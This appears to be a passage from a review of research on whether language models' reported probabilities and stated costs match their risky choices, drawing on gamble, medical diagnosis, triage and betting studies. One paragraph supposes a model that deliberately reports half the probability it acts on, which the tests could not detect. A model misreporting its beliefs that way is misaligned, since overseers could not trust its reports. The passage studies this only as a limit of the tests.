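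An equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases, but the sample was only 20 cases, with 20 verdicts per prompt in each. If a judge is evenly split between the two options, the majorities from two prompts will disagree about half the time by chance.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons behind most of this inconsistency are often the ones that matter least for ranking. They also matter little in many decisions, since choosing the worse of two nearly equal options does little harm. This is less reassuring when a calculation uses the scores themselves, as in the scan example.

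### Words in place of percentages

People often describe risks in words, so a model's choices should stay the same when a word replaces an equivalent percentage. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this with gambles.

They described the choices with prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979 to explain how people choose between risky options. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, typically feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and give probabilities weights that differ from their actual size. The study used these formulas for the value of an amount $x$ and the weight of a probability $p$:

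$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{\sigma} & x\ge 0\\ -\lambda(-x)^{\sigma} & x<0\end{cases}\qquad w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

A $\sigma$ below 1 means each extra dollar adds less value than the last. A $\lambda$ above 1 means losses count for more than equal gains, and a $\gamma$ of 1 leaves probabilities undistorted.

The researchers estimated what probability a word stood for by having a model choose between a stated percentage chance of winning $100 and, say, being "likely" to win $100. They used the percentage at which the model chose each option half the time. "Likely" stood for 50% with GPT-5-Mini and 65% with Qwen2.5 32B, while people in an earlier study had put it at 80%. With Qwen2.5 7B, "likely" stood for 5% and "unlikely" for 20%.

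These figures may partly reflect avoidance of vague odds. GPT-5-Mini usually chose a stated 5% chance of winning over a "possible" win, even though people had put "possible" at 60%. It may have interpreted the word correctly but avoided that option because it gave no number.

Wang, Lin and their colleagues then took 35 choices between gambles, presented each one 256 times, and replaced the percentages with words matched to each model. They did this for five open models. The table gives the fitted values with percentages, then with words in both options:

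| Model | Curvature of value, σ | Loss aversion, λ | Probability weighting, γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 → 0.59 | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.75 → 1.48 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.57 → 0.27 | 0.58 → 1.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.43 → 0.34 | 0.01 → 4.00 | 3.65 → 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.50 → 0.59 | 1.91 → 2.53 | 0.90 → 1.74 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.60 → 0.61 | 1.21 → 1.82 | 0.87 → 0.66 |

Some of these changes would matter in a decision. With percentages, the values for Qwen2.5 32B imply that it would accept a coin flip that could lose $100 only if it could win at least $138. With words, the minimum rises to $267. Mistral's values treat a 10% chance as 19% with percentages but as 5% with words, so they switch from overweighting unlikely outcomes to underweighting them. Sampling noise probably doesn't explain the changes, because most of the 95% intervals for loss aversion and probability weighting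 don't overlap.

However, the new values may not reflect new attitudes to risk. The loss aversion estimates for Llama and Qwen2.5 7B reached the limits of the allowed range, which usually means that the formula doesn't describe the choices. Only Mistral's fit met the study's standards both before and after the change.

Some of the words also matched the percentages only loosely. For Qwen2.5 32B, "somewhat likely" and "almost certain" replaced 10% and 90%, although the model's choices had implied 46% and 97.5%. The researchers scaled each pair to add up to 100%, here 32% and 68%, and used the scaled figures in the new fit. But the model saw only the words, so it may have judged a gamble with different odds from those in the fit. The match was much closer for Qwen2.5 14B, at 11% and 89%, and its values still changed.

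### Stated odds and past payoffs

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models three pairs of gambles, such as an 80% chance of $5,000 and a certain $3,500. Some prompts gave a description of the odds (the "D" in the title), and others gave a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble (the "H"). The researchers also swapped the options, turned gains into losses, and asked for no explanation, one sentence or a short mathematical explanation. They ran each of the 324 prompts ten times per model, and 360 people in the United States chose between the same gambles.

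The models fell into two groups. The choices of reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of an imaginary agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlations were below 0.5. The split remained when the researchers resampled the data to allow for noise, and when they reworded the opening of the prompt for eight models.

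Neither group of models chose much like people. The highest correlation between a leading model and the human participants was 0.42. The participants' correlation with the payoff-maximizing agent was only 0.14, but this doesn't make them irrational, since someone who takes the certain $3,500 may simply dislike risk.

Swapping the options is the cleanest test because it leaves the gambles unchanged. It barely affected the reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational ones. People responded to the swap much more like the reasoning models.

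The test of gains and losses is harder to interpret, because winning $5,000 and losing $5,000 are different outcomes, not two descriptions of one outcome. The study counts a model as consistent if it reverses its choice when gains become losses. A person who always prefers certainty would take both the sure gain of $3,500 and the sure loss of $3,500. That person would get the lowest possible score, although a single utility function can explain both choices. Someone who takes the sure gain but gambles to avoid the sure loss, as prospect theory predicts, would get a perfect score. People scored higher than conversational models on this test, but that doesn't show that people are less prone to framing effects.

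When past payoffs replaced the odds, conversational models moved much further from the payoff-maximizing agent, while the leading reasoning models moved less. People moved towards the higher expected payoff. Some change in the models may be reasonable, because a short history can misrepresent the gamble. For example, a payoff with a 10% chance has about a 12% chance of never appearing in 20 draws. But both groups of models received the same kind of histories, so missing information can't explain why one group changed so much more.

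Asking for an explanation also changed the models' choices. Asking for one sentence usually brought conversational models' choices closer to those of the payoff-maximizing agent, but asking for a mathematical explanation often helped less.

Ge and colleagues also show how much a fitted value can depend on the formula. They fitted two versions of prospect theory to people's choices between gambles with stated odds. One gave a $\sigma$ of 0.04, which implies extreme risk aversion, and the other gave 0.87, which is close to risk-neutral. Both had the same average squared error. The changes in Wang and Lin's table could likewise look different if another formula were fitted to the same choices.

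### Which effects shrink in stronger models

Larger models are less sensitive to paraphrase, at least for questions that have a correct answer. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), the rate of mismatched answers under paraphrase was 17.7% for Qwen-3 0.6B, 4.1% for Qwen-3 32B and 3.1% for GPT-4.1. Reasoning also reduced the rate for Qwen-3 8B, from 4.8% to 2.8%.

Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by about 3 to 6 percentage points in both small and large models. One possible reason is that a few paraphrases accidentally changed the question, which would lower every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

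Training for reasoning also seems to reduce the effect of option order. Ge and colleagues compared open models from the same families and found that the versions trained for mathematical reasoning behaved like the leading reasoning models. This is good evidence for simple gambles, where a model can calculate the expected payoff and ignore the presentation, but a model rating harm has no such calculation to rely on.

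The choice of rating scale still affects the scores that recent models give. Jo and colleagues tested five models from 2026. Raising three of them from their lowest to their highest level of reasoning reduced the average shift in scores by less than 0.02. For Qwen3.8 27B, the share of texts that changed category with the length of the scale rose from 19% to 22%. Most of the models were small, fast versions, so the largest ones might do better.

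Reasoning doesn't reliably make a judge's scores agree with its verdicts either. In *TrustJudge*, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the outputs of a reasoning model gave scores that conflicted with its verdicts in 59% of pairs, twice the rate of the ordinary version. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics had damaged its ability to judge, but they tested only one such model.

It's unclear whether stronger models do better when words replace percentages. Wang, Lin and their colleagues tested five models from 2024, which had to answer without reasoning. They also had no matched human group for comparison. People differ over what "likely" means too, so some of the instability may come from the words themselves.

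## Whether reported probabilities match the model's decisions

A model can report an accurate probability and then make a decision that doesn't fit it. This mismatch is hard to detect by comparing the two when the model's utilities are unknown. Suppose a model gives a patient a 12% chance of a heart defect and doesn't order a scan. It may be ignoring its estimate, or it may treat a missed defect as only five times as bad as a needless scan, which would put the threshold for scanning at 16.7%.

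One patient's case can't show whether a model's reported probabilities match its decisions, but many cases can provide evidence, because some patterns of choices don't fit any utilities. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues identified these patterns. They asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, so the model couldn't adjust either answer to match the other. This is harder to do with people, because stating a probability can change what a person does next.

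### Two conditions that need no utilities

If a model acts on the probability it reports, that probability should contain all the information about the patient's true state that influences the decision. Yamin and colleagues call this sufficiency. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients and diagnoses it in 50 of them. If 22 of those 50 have the disease but only 8 of the other 50 do, the 30% is perfectly calibrated, since 30 of the 100 are ill. But it leaves out information that affected the diagnoses, because the patients the model diagnosed were more likely to be ill than the others.

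In symbols, let $\theta$ be 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, let $p$ be the reported probability, and let $a$ be the action. Sufficiency requires that

$$P(\theta=1\mid p,a)=P(\theta=1\mid p)$$

Once we know the probability the model reports, learning the model's action should tell us nothing more about whether the disease is present. This condition also holds for loss-averse agents of the kind prospect theory describes, so loss aversion can't explain a model's failure to meet it.

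The test assumes that utilities depend only on the action and the disease. A model that assigned lower utility to missing a defect in a younger patient could fail the test even while acting on its reported probability, because its decisions would also reflect age. Yamin and colleagues accept this limitation because utilities that could depend on everything about a patient could explain any choices.

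The other condition, monotonicity, is that choices should shift in one direction as the reported probability rises. With two actions, this means that a higher reported probability of disease should never make the model less likely to diagnose it. But if the model can also defer, deferrals may become more common as the probability rises from low to moderate, then rarer as it approaches certainty.

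To handle this, the researchers give each action a value $d_a=u(a,1)-u(a,0)$, which is how much better the action is when the disease is present than when it is absent. If $q_a(p)$ is the share of cases in which the model takes action $a$ at probability $p$, then for any higher probability $p'$,

$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a\;\le\;\sum_a q_a(p')\,d_a$$

For example, suppose ruling out the disease has a value of 0, deferring 0.5 and diagnosing 1. At low probabilities, the model rules out the disease in 80% of cases and defers in 20%, for an average value of 0.10. At medium probabilities, it rules out the disease in 30%, defers in 50% and diagnoses in 20%, for an average of 0.45. At high probabilities, it defers in 10% and diagnoses in 90%, for an average of 0.95. The average rises throughout, even though deferrals rise and then fall. Nobody knows the true values, so the researchers search for any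 set of values that makes the average rise with the probability, and the model's choices fail the test only if no such set exists.

Yamin and colleagues proved that these two conditions are the only ones that can be tested without assumptions about the model's utilities. If both hold, the data could have come from an agent that believes the reported probabilities and chooses roughly by expected utility, with some randomness.

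But passing doesn't prove that the model has this belief. Random numbers paired with random actions would satisfy sufficiency, and a model that acted on one probability but always reported half of it would satisfy both conditions. For example, a model that considers a miss 10 times as bad as a false alarm would scan whenever the chance of a defect exceeds 9.1%. If it reported 4.5% at that point, its choices would look like those of an honest model that considers a miss 21 times as bad. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests couldn't rule out deliberate misreporting.

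### Results on four medical tasks

The researchers applied both tests to structural heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. The heart and diabetes cases came from real patient records and a US health survey, and the children's cases came from statistical models built by a pediatric expert. Each task had 200 cases, and the model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

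All 16 combinations of task and model setting failed the sufficiency test. To measure how much this mattered, the researchers trained a program to predict the true condition from the reported probability alone, then from the probability and the action together. The table gives the percentage by which adding the action reduced the squared error of the predictions:

| Model setting | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
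|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4 | 6.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 30.1 | 15.2 |

An improvement of 4.9% is small and would lower a Brier score of 0.200 to 0.190. The improvement was clearly above zero in only 8 of the 16 combinations, so many of the failures that the statistical test detected had little practical effect. The task matters about as much as the model. For heart disease, even GPT-5 with high reasoning left out a fair amount of information, and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than Llama.

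The figures for diabetes may be near zero only because the model gave almost every patient the same diagnosis. Diagnoses that barely vary can't reveal what the reported probability leaves out, even if it leaves out a lot. The model's choices about diabetes also responded weakly to the reported probability, which is consistent with this explanation.

On the monotonicity test, choices shifted steadily in 9 of the 16 combinations. In six more, including all four for diabetes, the data were compatible with either a steady shift or no change at some steps. Only Llama's choices about fever clearly violated monotonicity. In most combinations, then, choices shift in the expected direction as the reported probability changes, even where that probability omits something that affects them.

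Noise may account for part of the sufficiency failures. When the researchers repeated a question, the reported probability varied with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Some patients given 30% would therefore get 20% on another try, and others 40%. A decision from a separate conversation helps distinguish these patients, so it adds information even if both answers draw on the same judgment. As expected, recalibrating the numbers didn't remove the failures, because changing every 30% to 40% adds no information about individual patients.

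A model's belief about a disease also shouldn't depend on how its answer will be scored. Telling GPT-5 with high reasoning that its answers would be scored by squared error changed its probabilities no more than repeating the prompt did. Llama's probabilities typically changed by 22 points, more than twice their variation between repeats.

Yamin and colleagues also ran an iterated-expectation test, which checks the probabilities against the law of total probability. Under this law, a patient's overall chance of disease equals the average of the chances with and without, say, an abnormal heart tracing, weighted by how likely each result is. The models' probabilities usually deviated from the law by much more than those of a program trained on the true probabilities.

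No model was consistently best on this test, and doing well on the decision tests didn't guarantee doing well here. A model can act on its estimate for each patient even when those estimates are inconsistent with each other, so checking that the probabilities are consistent is a poor substitute for checking the decisions.

### One number behind sixteen answers

If each answer is a noisy reading, many answers should give a better estimate than one. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains. The models had to screen patients for chronic kidney disease, identify werewolves in a hidden-role game, and predict which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher average result. Three questions asked how likely the relevant event was, as a number, a range or a phrase such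 as "somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to screen the patient.

The researchers assumed that all 16 answers depend on one unseen number $z$ between 0 and 1, which they call the latent belief. For a yes-or-no decision, the chance of acting follows

$$\ln\frac{P(a=1)}{1-P(a=1)}=\alpha+\beta\ln\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad \beta>0$$

The constant $\alpha$ helps set the threshold, which is the belief at which the model acts half the time, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the model's behavior changes near that threshold. If the threshold is 0.091 and the belief is 0.12, a model with a $\beta$ of 3 acts 72% of the time, and one with a $\beta$ of 30 almost always acts.

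After fitting these constants on some cases, Smolin and Wilder estimated $z$ for new cases from the answers to the three likelihood questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also estimated $z$ from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, against 50% by chance. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Adding a second unseen number made almost no difference.

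For the strongest models, predictions also remained accurate when the researchers fitted the formula on two domains and tested it on the third. This counts against the objection that a flexible enough formula can fit anything. Wilder argues in *do llms have beliefs* that calling something a belief is useful if it helps an observer predict what a system will do. On that view, $z$ summarizes the model's behavior and need not be a number inside the model.

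Most users will ask for one probability rather than 16 answers. For the best models, that probability alone recovered over 90% of the full set's predictive performance, measured as improvement over chance. For example, if the other answers rank 90% of pairs correctly and the reported probability alone ranks 87% correctly, they improve on the 50% expected by chance by 40 and 37 percentage points, so the probability recovers 92.5% of the performance. Weaker models' probabilities recovered much less.

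This is compatible with the failures in the medical study, because a number can predict most of a model's decisions and still omit something that a statistical test detects. Smolin and Wilder found that decisions by capable models added little information about the truth beyond the latent belief. However, they had estimated that belief from the same decisions, which makes this version of the sufficiency test easier to pass.

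### Three ways to state the same threshold

Good predictions don't show that a model applies the threshold it was given. Twelve of the 13 decision questions stated when to act, in three forms that imply the same choices for anyone who maximizes expected payoff. For example, one prompt told the model to screen a patient if the chance of kidney disease was at least 10%. Another said that a missed case was nine times as bad as a needless screening. A third offered a bet that won nine points if the patient had the disease and lost one point if not.

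Weaker models treated these as different problems, and often required a higher probability before accepting a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra stayed much closer to the stated threshold in every form. A higher threshold for bets could reflect risk aversion, so it doesn't prove that a weaker model's belief changed. But a weaker model that is told to act at a probability of 10% may not act until the probability is higher.

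A model's reported probability also depends on the reasoning it happens to write first. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each one. About half the variance in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If the answers to a case had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average answers for each piece of reasoning would have a standard deviation of about 7 points.

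This limits how well a probability from one conversation can match a decision from another, because the two may follow different reasoning. Probabilities and decisions predicted each other better when both followed the same text. The researchers tested only two models, neither of them the strongest in the study, so the share could differ for other models.

### Bets against reported confidence

Models' reported probabilities matched their bets much less closely. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for the probabilities of future events from 366 Metaculus questions. They then gave each model $100 to bet on the same events at the market's odds, with the goal of maximizing either its expected money or the expected logarithm of its money.

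If a model reports 60% for an event that the market puts at 45%, it should bet that the event will happen. To maximize the logarithm, it should stake the share

$$f=\frac{p-m}{1-m}$$

where $p$ is its own probability and $m$ is the market's. Here that is 0.15/0.55, or about $27.

Each model chose the side that its reported probability favored in at most 79% of its bets, and the GPT models chose the wrong side in more than half of theirs. The bets weren't random, because each model mostly chose the same side under both goals. The models also seemed able to do the arithmetic. When Pal and colleagues offered bets on a fair coin at odds that implied a 25% or 75% chance of heads, six of the seven models always chose the right side.

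One possible explanation is that the models bet on whichever outcome they considered likelier and ignored the price. A model that reports 60% when the market price implies 80% should bet against the event, but this mistake would make it bet on it. The coin test can't reveal the mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is likelier.

Close calls could also explain some of the mismatches, but not all of them. If a model reports 60% and the market probability is 61%, a small change in the model's estimate between conversations can reverse which bet is correct. But under the logarithmic goal, the best stake in a close call is tiny, and most models' bets were further from the best stake than not betting would have been.

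In another experiment in the study, models could search for the answer to a trivia question if they were unsure. They generally searched more when their confidence was low, but the link was only moderate, and for Mistral's reported confidence it was close to zero. Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong. GPT-4o was fairly consistent about defending confident answers and revising doubtful ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was no more consistent than much smaller models.

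Pal and colleagues conclude that calibration is a poor predictor of whether a model acts on its confidence. The correlation between the two averaged 0.17 across their experiments. However, with only seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the results don't rule out a fairly strong link. They do show that a well-calibrated model doesn't necessarily act on its confidence.

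### Contracts to write code

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that models' decisions closely matched their reported probabilities in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They offered models a series of nine contracts to write short programs. Success earned $1 and failure cost $1, and each model could solve about half the tasks. For each contract, the model reported its chance of success and accepted or declined the work in the same reply.

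For each level of profit so far, the researchers found the probability threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. Barkan and colleagues then used them to work out a utility for each amount of money. At the threshold $p_T$, a model with $w$ dollars should be indifferent between accepting and declining, which implies

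$$u(w+1)-u(w)=\frac{1-p_T}{p_T}\,\bigl[u(w)-u(w-1)\bigr]$$

For example, a model that accepts an even-money bet only when the probability of winning is above 60% treats losing a dollar as 1.5 times as bad as winning a dollar is good. By this measure, all the models were risk-averse.

These utilities always rise with money, which the researchers take as further evidence of rationality. But the formula guarantees that increase for any threshold between 0 and 1, so a model couldn't have failed the check. The thresholds are real evidence, although the test was lenient. The researchers chose each threshold to fit the decisions, and if a model accepts 95% of contracts, a threshold of zero predicts at least 95% of its decisions correctly. The model also wrote the probability immediately before the decision, which makes agreement easier than it would be across separate conversations.

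Even decisions that fit the models' reported probabilities were often bad, because those probabilities were too high. Every model predicted success on more than half the tasks, even after repeated failures. With experience, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose, but its reported chance of success fell much less than its acceptance rate.

Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion. Failure may also have changed the model's decisions without fully changing the probability it reported. Because the researchers had no independent measure of the model's utilities, the fitted threshold would look the same in both cases.

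### Declining to answer when mistakes are expensive

The mismatch is easier to detect when the prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models with a scoring rule in which a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost $\lambda$ points, and declining to answer scored 0. A model should therefore answer only when its confidence is at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

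The ten models in the main comparison almost never declined to answer, whatever the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's decisions matched its reported confidence in 62% of cases at penalties of 10 or more, the highest rate of any model. DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning matched in only 12%. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

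When a program applied the threshold to the reported confidence instead, every model's score improved. GPT-5-nano's average, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to just below zero. The reported confidence therefore contained useful information that the models hadn't used. But no model reached zero, the score for declining every question, because the reported confidence was too high.

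### Why the findings differ

General capability explains part of the difference. In Smolin and Wilder's study, more capable models made decisions that better matched their probabilities, and in the medical study Llama 4 Scout's numbers left out the most. The small models discussed earlier also fit this pattern, since a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted their own probabilities.

But a model's strength doesn't guarantee that its decisions will match its reported probabilities. DeepSeek-R1 did well on fever and badly on heart disease, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble with challenges from users. Pal and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones might bet more sensibly. GPT-5.6 Terra's good results on Smolin and Wilder's bets are encouraging, but those bets were simpler and gave the model no market forecast to compare with its own.

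Whether a model's decisions match its reported probabilities also depends on the type of decision. Screening a patient and not screening are both ordinary answers, but declining to answer goes against a model's strong habit of answering. The researchers who varied the penalties suggest that this habit overrides the reported confidence. A model that follows a 10% threshold for kidney screening may therefore still answer an exam question when it should decline.

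Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how strict the tests are. For example, a model might report a 12%, 30% and 60% chance of a defect for three patients and scan only the third. That decision fits the order of the probabilities, and any threshold between 30% and 60% would explain it. But if the prompt said that a missed defect was ten times as bad as a needless scan, the model should have scanned all three. The same choices would score very well on Smolin and Wilder's ranking measure but poorly on a test that used the stated ratio of harms.

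The more lenient tests are enough for someone who only wants to predict which patients a model will scan, but a hospital that wants the model to follow the hospital's cost ratio needs the stricter test. If researchers don't fix the threshold in advance, they may attribute a mismatch to the model's own cost ratio when the model has failed to use the probability it reported.

### Agreement without influence

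All this evidence is correlational. When the probability and the decision come from separate conversations, the written number can't affect the decision, because the decision prompt doesn't contain it. Any agreement must come from something that influences both, such as an abnormal heart tracing that raises the reported probability and makes the model more likely to decide on a diagnosis.

Smolin and Wilder's reasoning experiment comes closer to a causal test, since different reasoning led to different probabilities for the same case. But it varied the whole reasoning text without isolating any number in it. The experiment therefore shows that what a model writes can affect its later answers, but it doesn't show that a reported probability determines a decision.

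In the contract experiment, the model gave its probability before its decision in the same reply, so the number could have influenced the decision. The model might equally have already been inclined to accept and chosen a number to match. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) gives some support to the second explanation. If reported confidence mainly reflects how committed a model is to an answer, it will agree with the model's decisions without guiding them. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to change a reported 80% chance of success to 30% before the model decides, and see whether it still accepts the contract.

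## Whether reported utilities match the model's decisions

If a model reports that a missed diagnosis is ten times as bad as a false alarm, its decisions should fit that ratio. Researchers can check this by comparing the ratio it reports with the ratio that best explains many of its decisions.

### From diagnoses to costs

In their study of revealed preferences, Yamin and colleagues did this with the same four medical tasks they had used to test reported probabilities. They again asked for the probability in one conversation and for a decision to diagnose, rule out or defer in another. The researchers assumed that three costs explain these decisions: $c_{FP}$ for a false alarm, $c_{FN}$ for a miss and $c_D$ for deferring, which costs the same whether or not the patient is ill. At a reported probability $p$, the expected costs are

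$$L_{\text{diagnose}}=(1-p)\,c_{FP},\qquad L_{\text{rule out}}=p\,c_{FN},\qquad L_{\text{defer}}=c_D$$

A model won't always choose the cheapest option, so the researchers used a logit model, as in the hotel study, but with three options:

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{-L_a/\beta}}{\sum_{b}e^{-L_b/\beta}}$$

A larger $\beta$ makes the choices more random. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the costs are 4 for a false alarm, 12 for a miss and 2 for deferring. For a patient with a 30% chance of disease, the expected costs are 2.8 for diagnosing, 3.6 for ruling out and 2 for deferring. The formula predicts that the model defers 61% of the time, diagnoses 27% and rules the disease out 12%. Software searches for the costs that make the model's actual decisions most likely.

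We can recover only the ratios between the costs from the decisions. If we double all three costs and $\beta$, every predicted percentage stays the same, so we can't distinguish the two versions using any set of decisions. The researchers therefore set $\beta$ to 1 and reported two ratios. In this example, the cost of a miss is 3 times that of a false alarm, and the cost of a deferral is half that of a false alarm.

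With $\beta$ fixed, the larger the costs are overall, the more closely the choices follow expected cost. If we double the costs in the example but leave $\beta$ at 1, the model defers 80% of the time instead of 61%. This sensitivity to expected utility doesn't show whether the costs are sensible, since a model could follow absurd costs very consistently.

### Stated costs and fitted costs

Yamin and colleagues also asked each model what the three costs should be, once for the condition in general and once for each of a sample of patients. They then worked out which decision had the lowest expected cost at the reported probability and counted how often the model had made it. The table gives the percentage of decisions that matched:

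| Model | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for the patient | Costs fitted to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 | 28.0 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 | 57.9 | 74.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 | 60.4 | 61.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2 | 32.4 | 73.1 |

The costs that GPT-5 stated with minimal reasoning matched fewer than a third of its decisions, which is worse than picking one of the three options at random. Llama's stated costs did much better. When Llama stated them for a particular patient, they explained its decisions almost as well as the fitted costs did.

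The models' stated ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm was often higher than their decisions implied. This could mislead a doctor who relies on the stated ratio. If a model's stated ratio is 10 but it decides as if the ratio were 3, the doctor would expect it to order a scan for a patient with a 12% risk, but it wouldn't.

Some of the mismatch may come from the wording of the questions. The models were asked what the costs "should be" in a system for supporting clinical decisions, not what costs they use. The decision prompt asked whether the model *could* make a decision, and "No" counted as a deferral. Only the cost prompt described deferral as sending the patient for further testing. A model could therefore assign a high cost to further testing and still answer that it couldn't decide.

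### Whether fitted costs have an unfair advantage

The researchers scored the fitted costs on the same decisions they had used to fit them, which gave the fitted costs an advantage over the stated ones. It would be fairer to fit the costs to the decisions for half of the patients and test them on the other half.

Overfitting probably explains only a small part of the gap, because each fit had just three adjustable costs and about 200 patients. The fit maximized the likelihood of the decisions under the logit formula, not the number of exact matches, so the fitted costs did not always match the most decisions. In three of the 16 combinations of model and task, the costs stated in general matched more. For example, Llama's stated costs matched 66.0% of its decisions about crying, against 60.3% for the fitted costs.

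A bigger advantage is that fitted costs can compensate for errors in the reported probabilities, as with the model that reported half the probability it acted on. If a model with a true ratio of 10 reported twice the probability it acted on, the fitted ratio would be 4.5, and an accurate answer of 10 would look exaggerated.

Yamin and colleagues checked whether noise in the reported probabilities affected the fitted ratios. Adding random errors that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the typical ratio by at most 2.5%, and averaging five reported probabilities per patient changed it by less than 2%. These checks make random error an unlikely explanation, but they can't detect a model that consistently reports probabilities that are too high or too low.

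Some decisions were also very easy to fit. In the diabetes cases, the fitted costs matched 98.6% of decisions by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, while its stated costs matched none. A score that high is easy to reach when a model gives nearly every patient the same answer, and the study reports that models almost always deferred in some settings. Excluding the diabetes cases raises the average match across models from 45% to about 50% for costs stated in general and lowers it from 73% to about 68% for fitted costs, which shrinks the gap by about a third.

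Tests on new decisions would be more convincing. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' choices in games where self-interest conflicts with the interests of others or the environment. Those preferences generally predicted choices in a different game as well as, or better than, the priorities assigned in the prompt. Preferences measured in separate questions were less dependable. Without an assigned persona, the models seemed more concerned about others and the environment in those questions than in the games. This suggests that a model's choices in one game contain information about its choices in another that its stated preferences miss.

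### Supplying a cost function

A hospital that doesn't like a model's default costs can put its own in the prompt. Yamin and colleagues tested this by supplying several sets of costs and refitting the cost ratios to the model's new decisions. They measured progress toward the specified ratio on a logarithmic scale, so if a model starts at 2 and the prompt specifies 8, a new ratio of 4 counts as halfway.

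The ratios usually moved in the right direction, but many stopped short of the target or overshot it. GPT-5's ratios moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's ratios moved the wrong way most often, and Llama's overshot most often.

The researchers also predicted how much each prompt would reduce the total cost of the model's decisions, by keeping the reported probabilities fixed and replacing the fitted costs with the requested ones. The correlation between the predicted and actual reductions was 0.56. This is better evidence for the fitted costs than the matches in the table above, because the predictions used only decisions from before the change. But part of the correlation may arise because a model whose original decisions had a high total cost under the requested costs had more room to improve.

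When Yamin and colleagues instead used the costs they had fitted to the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.91. This increase suggests that the first predictions failed mainly because the models didn't fully adopt the requested costs. The higher correlation is weaker evidence that the method can predict behavior, because the fitted costs come from the same decisions whose effects they explain.

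If a model moves only part of the way toward the requested ratio, its decision may not change. For example, if the hospital asks for a ratio of 10 and the model's ratio rises only from 2 to 5, a patient with a 12% risk still doesn't get a scan.

### Emergency triage

In a study of emergency care, newer models more closely followed instructions about how bad each kind of error was. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested six models at three levels of reasoning on 1,248 written cases, such as a 58-year-old former smoker who had passed red urine once without pain. In separate conversations, they asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and whether the patient should go to the emergency department. They then repeated the second question, telling the model how bad a missed emergency was compared with an unnecessary visit,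 using seven ratios from a hundredth as bad to a hundred times as bad.

The GPT and DeepSeek models tracked the requested ratios closely when they reasoned first. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning, while GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded to the ratios without reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 consistently shifted in the right direction but not far enough, especially when the requested ratios were extreme. For each model and prompt, a single fitted ratio explained roughly 80 to 100% of the decisions. Overfitting can't explain much of that, since the fit had few parameters and many cases.

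These results are better than those for the diagnoses, but the task was also easier. The model had only two options, and the prompt told it to minimize expected cost. The newer models may also have been more capable, so the study can't show which difference mattered most.

Yamin and colleagues used the method to reexamine a safety failure in ChatGPT Health, a consumer service reportedly based on GPT-5-mini. An earlier study had found that the service sent only 48% of clear emergencies to the emergency department. Yet GPT-5-mini's probabilities separated emergencies from other cases well. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary visits.

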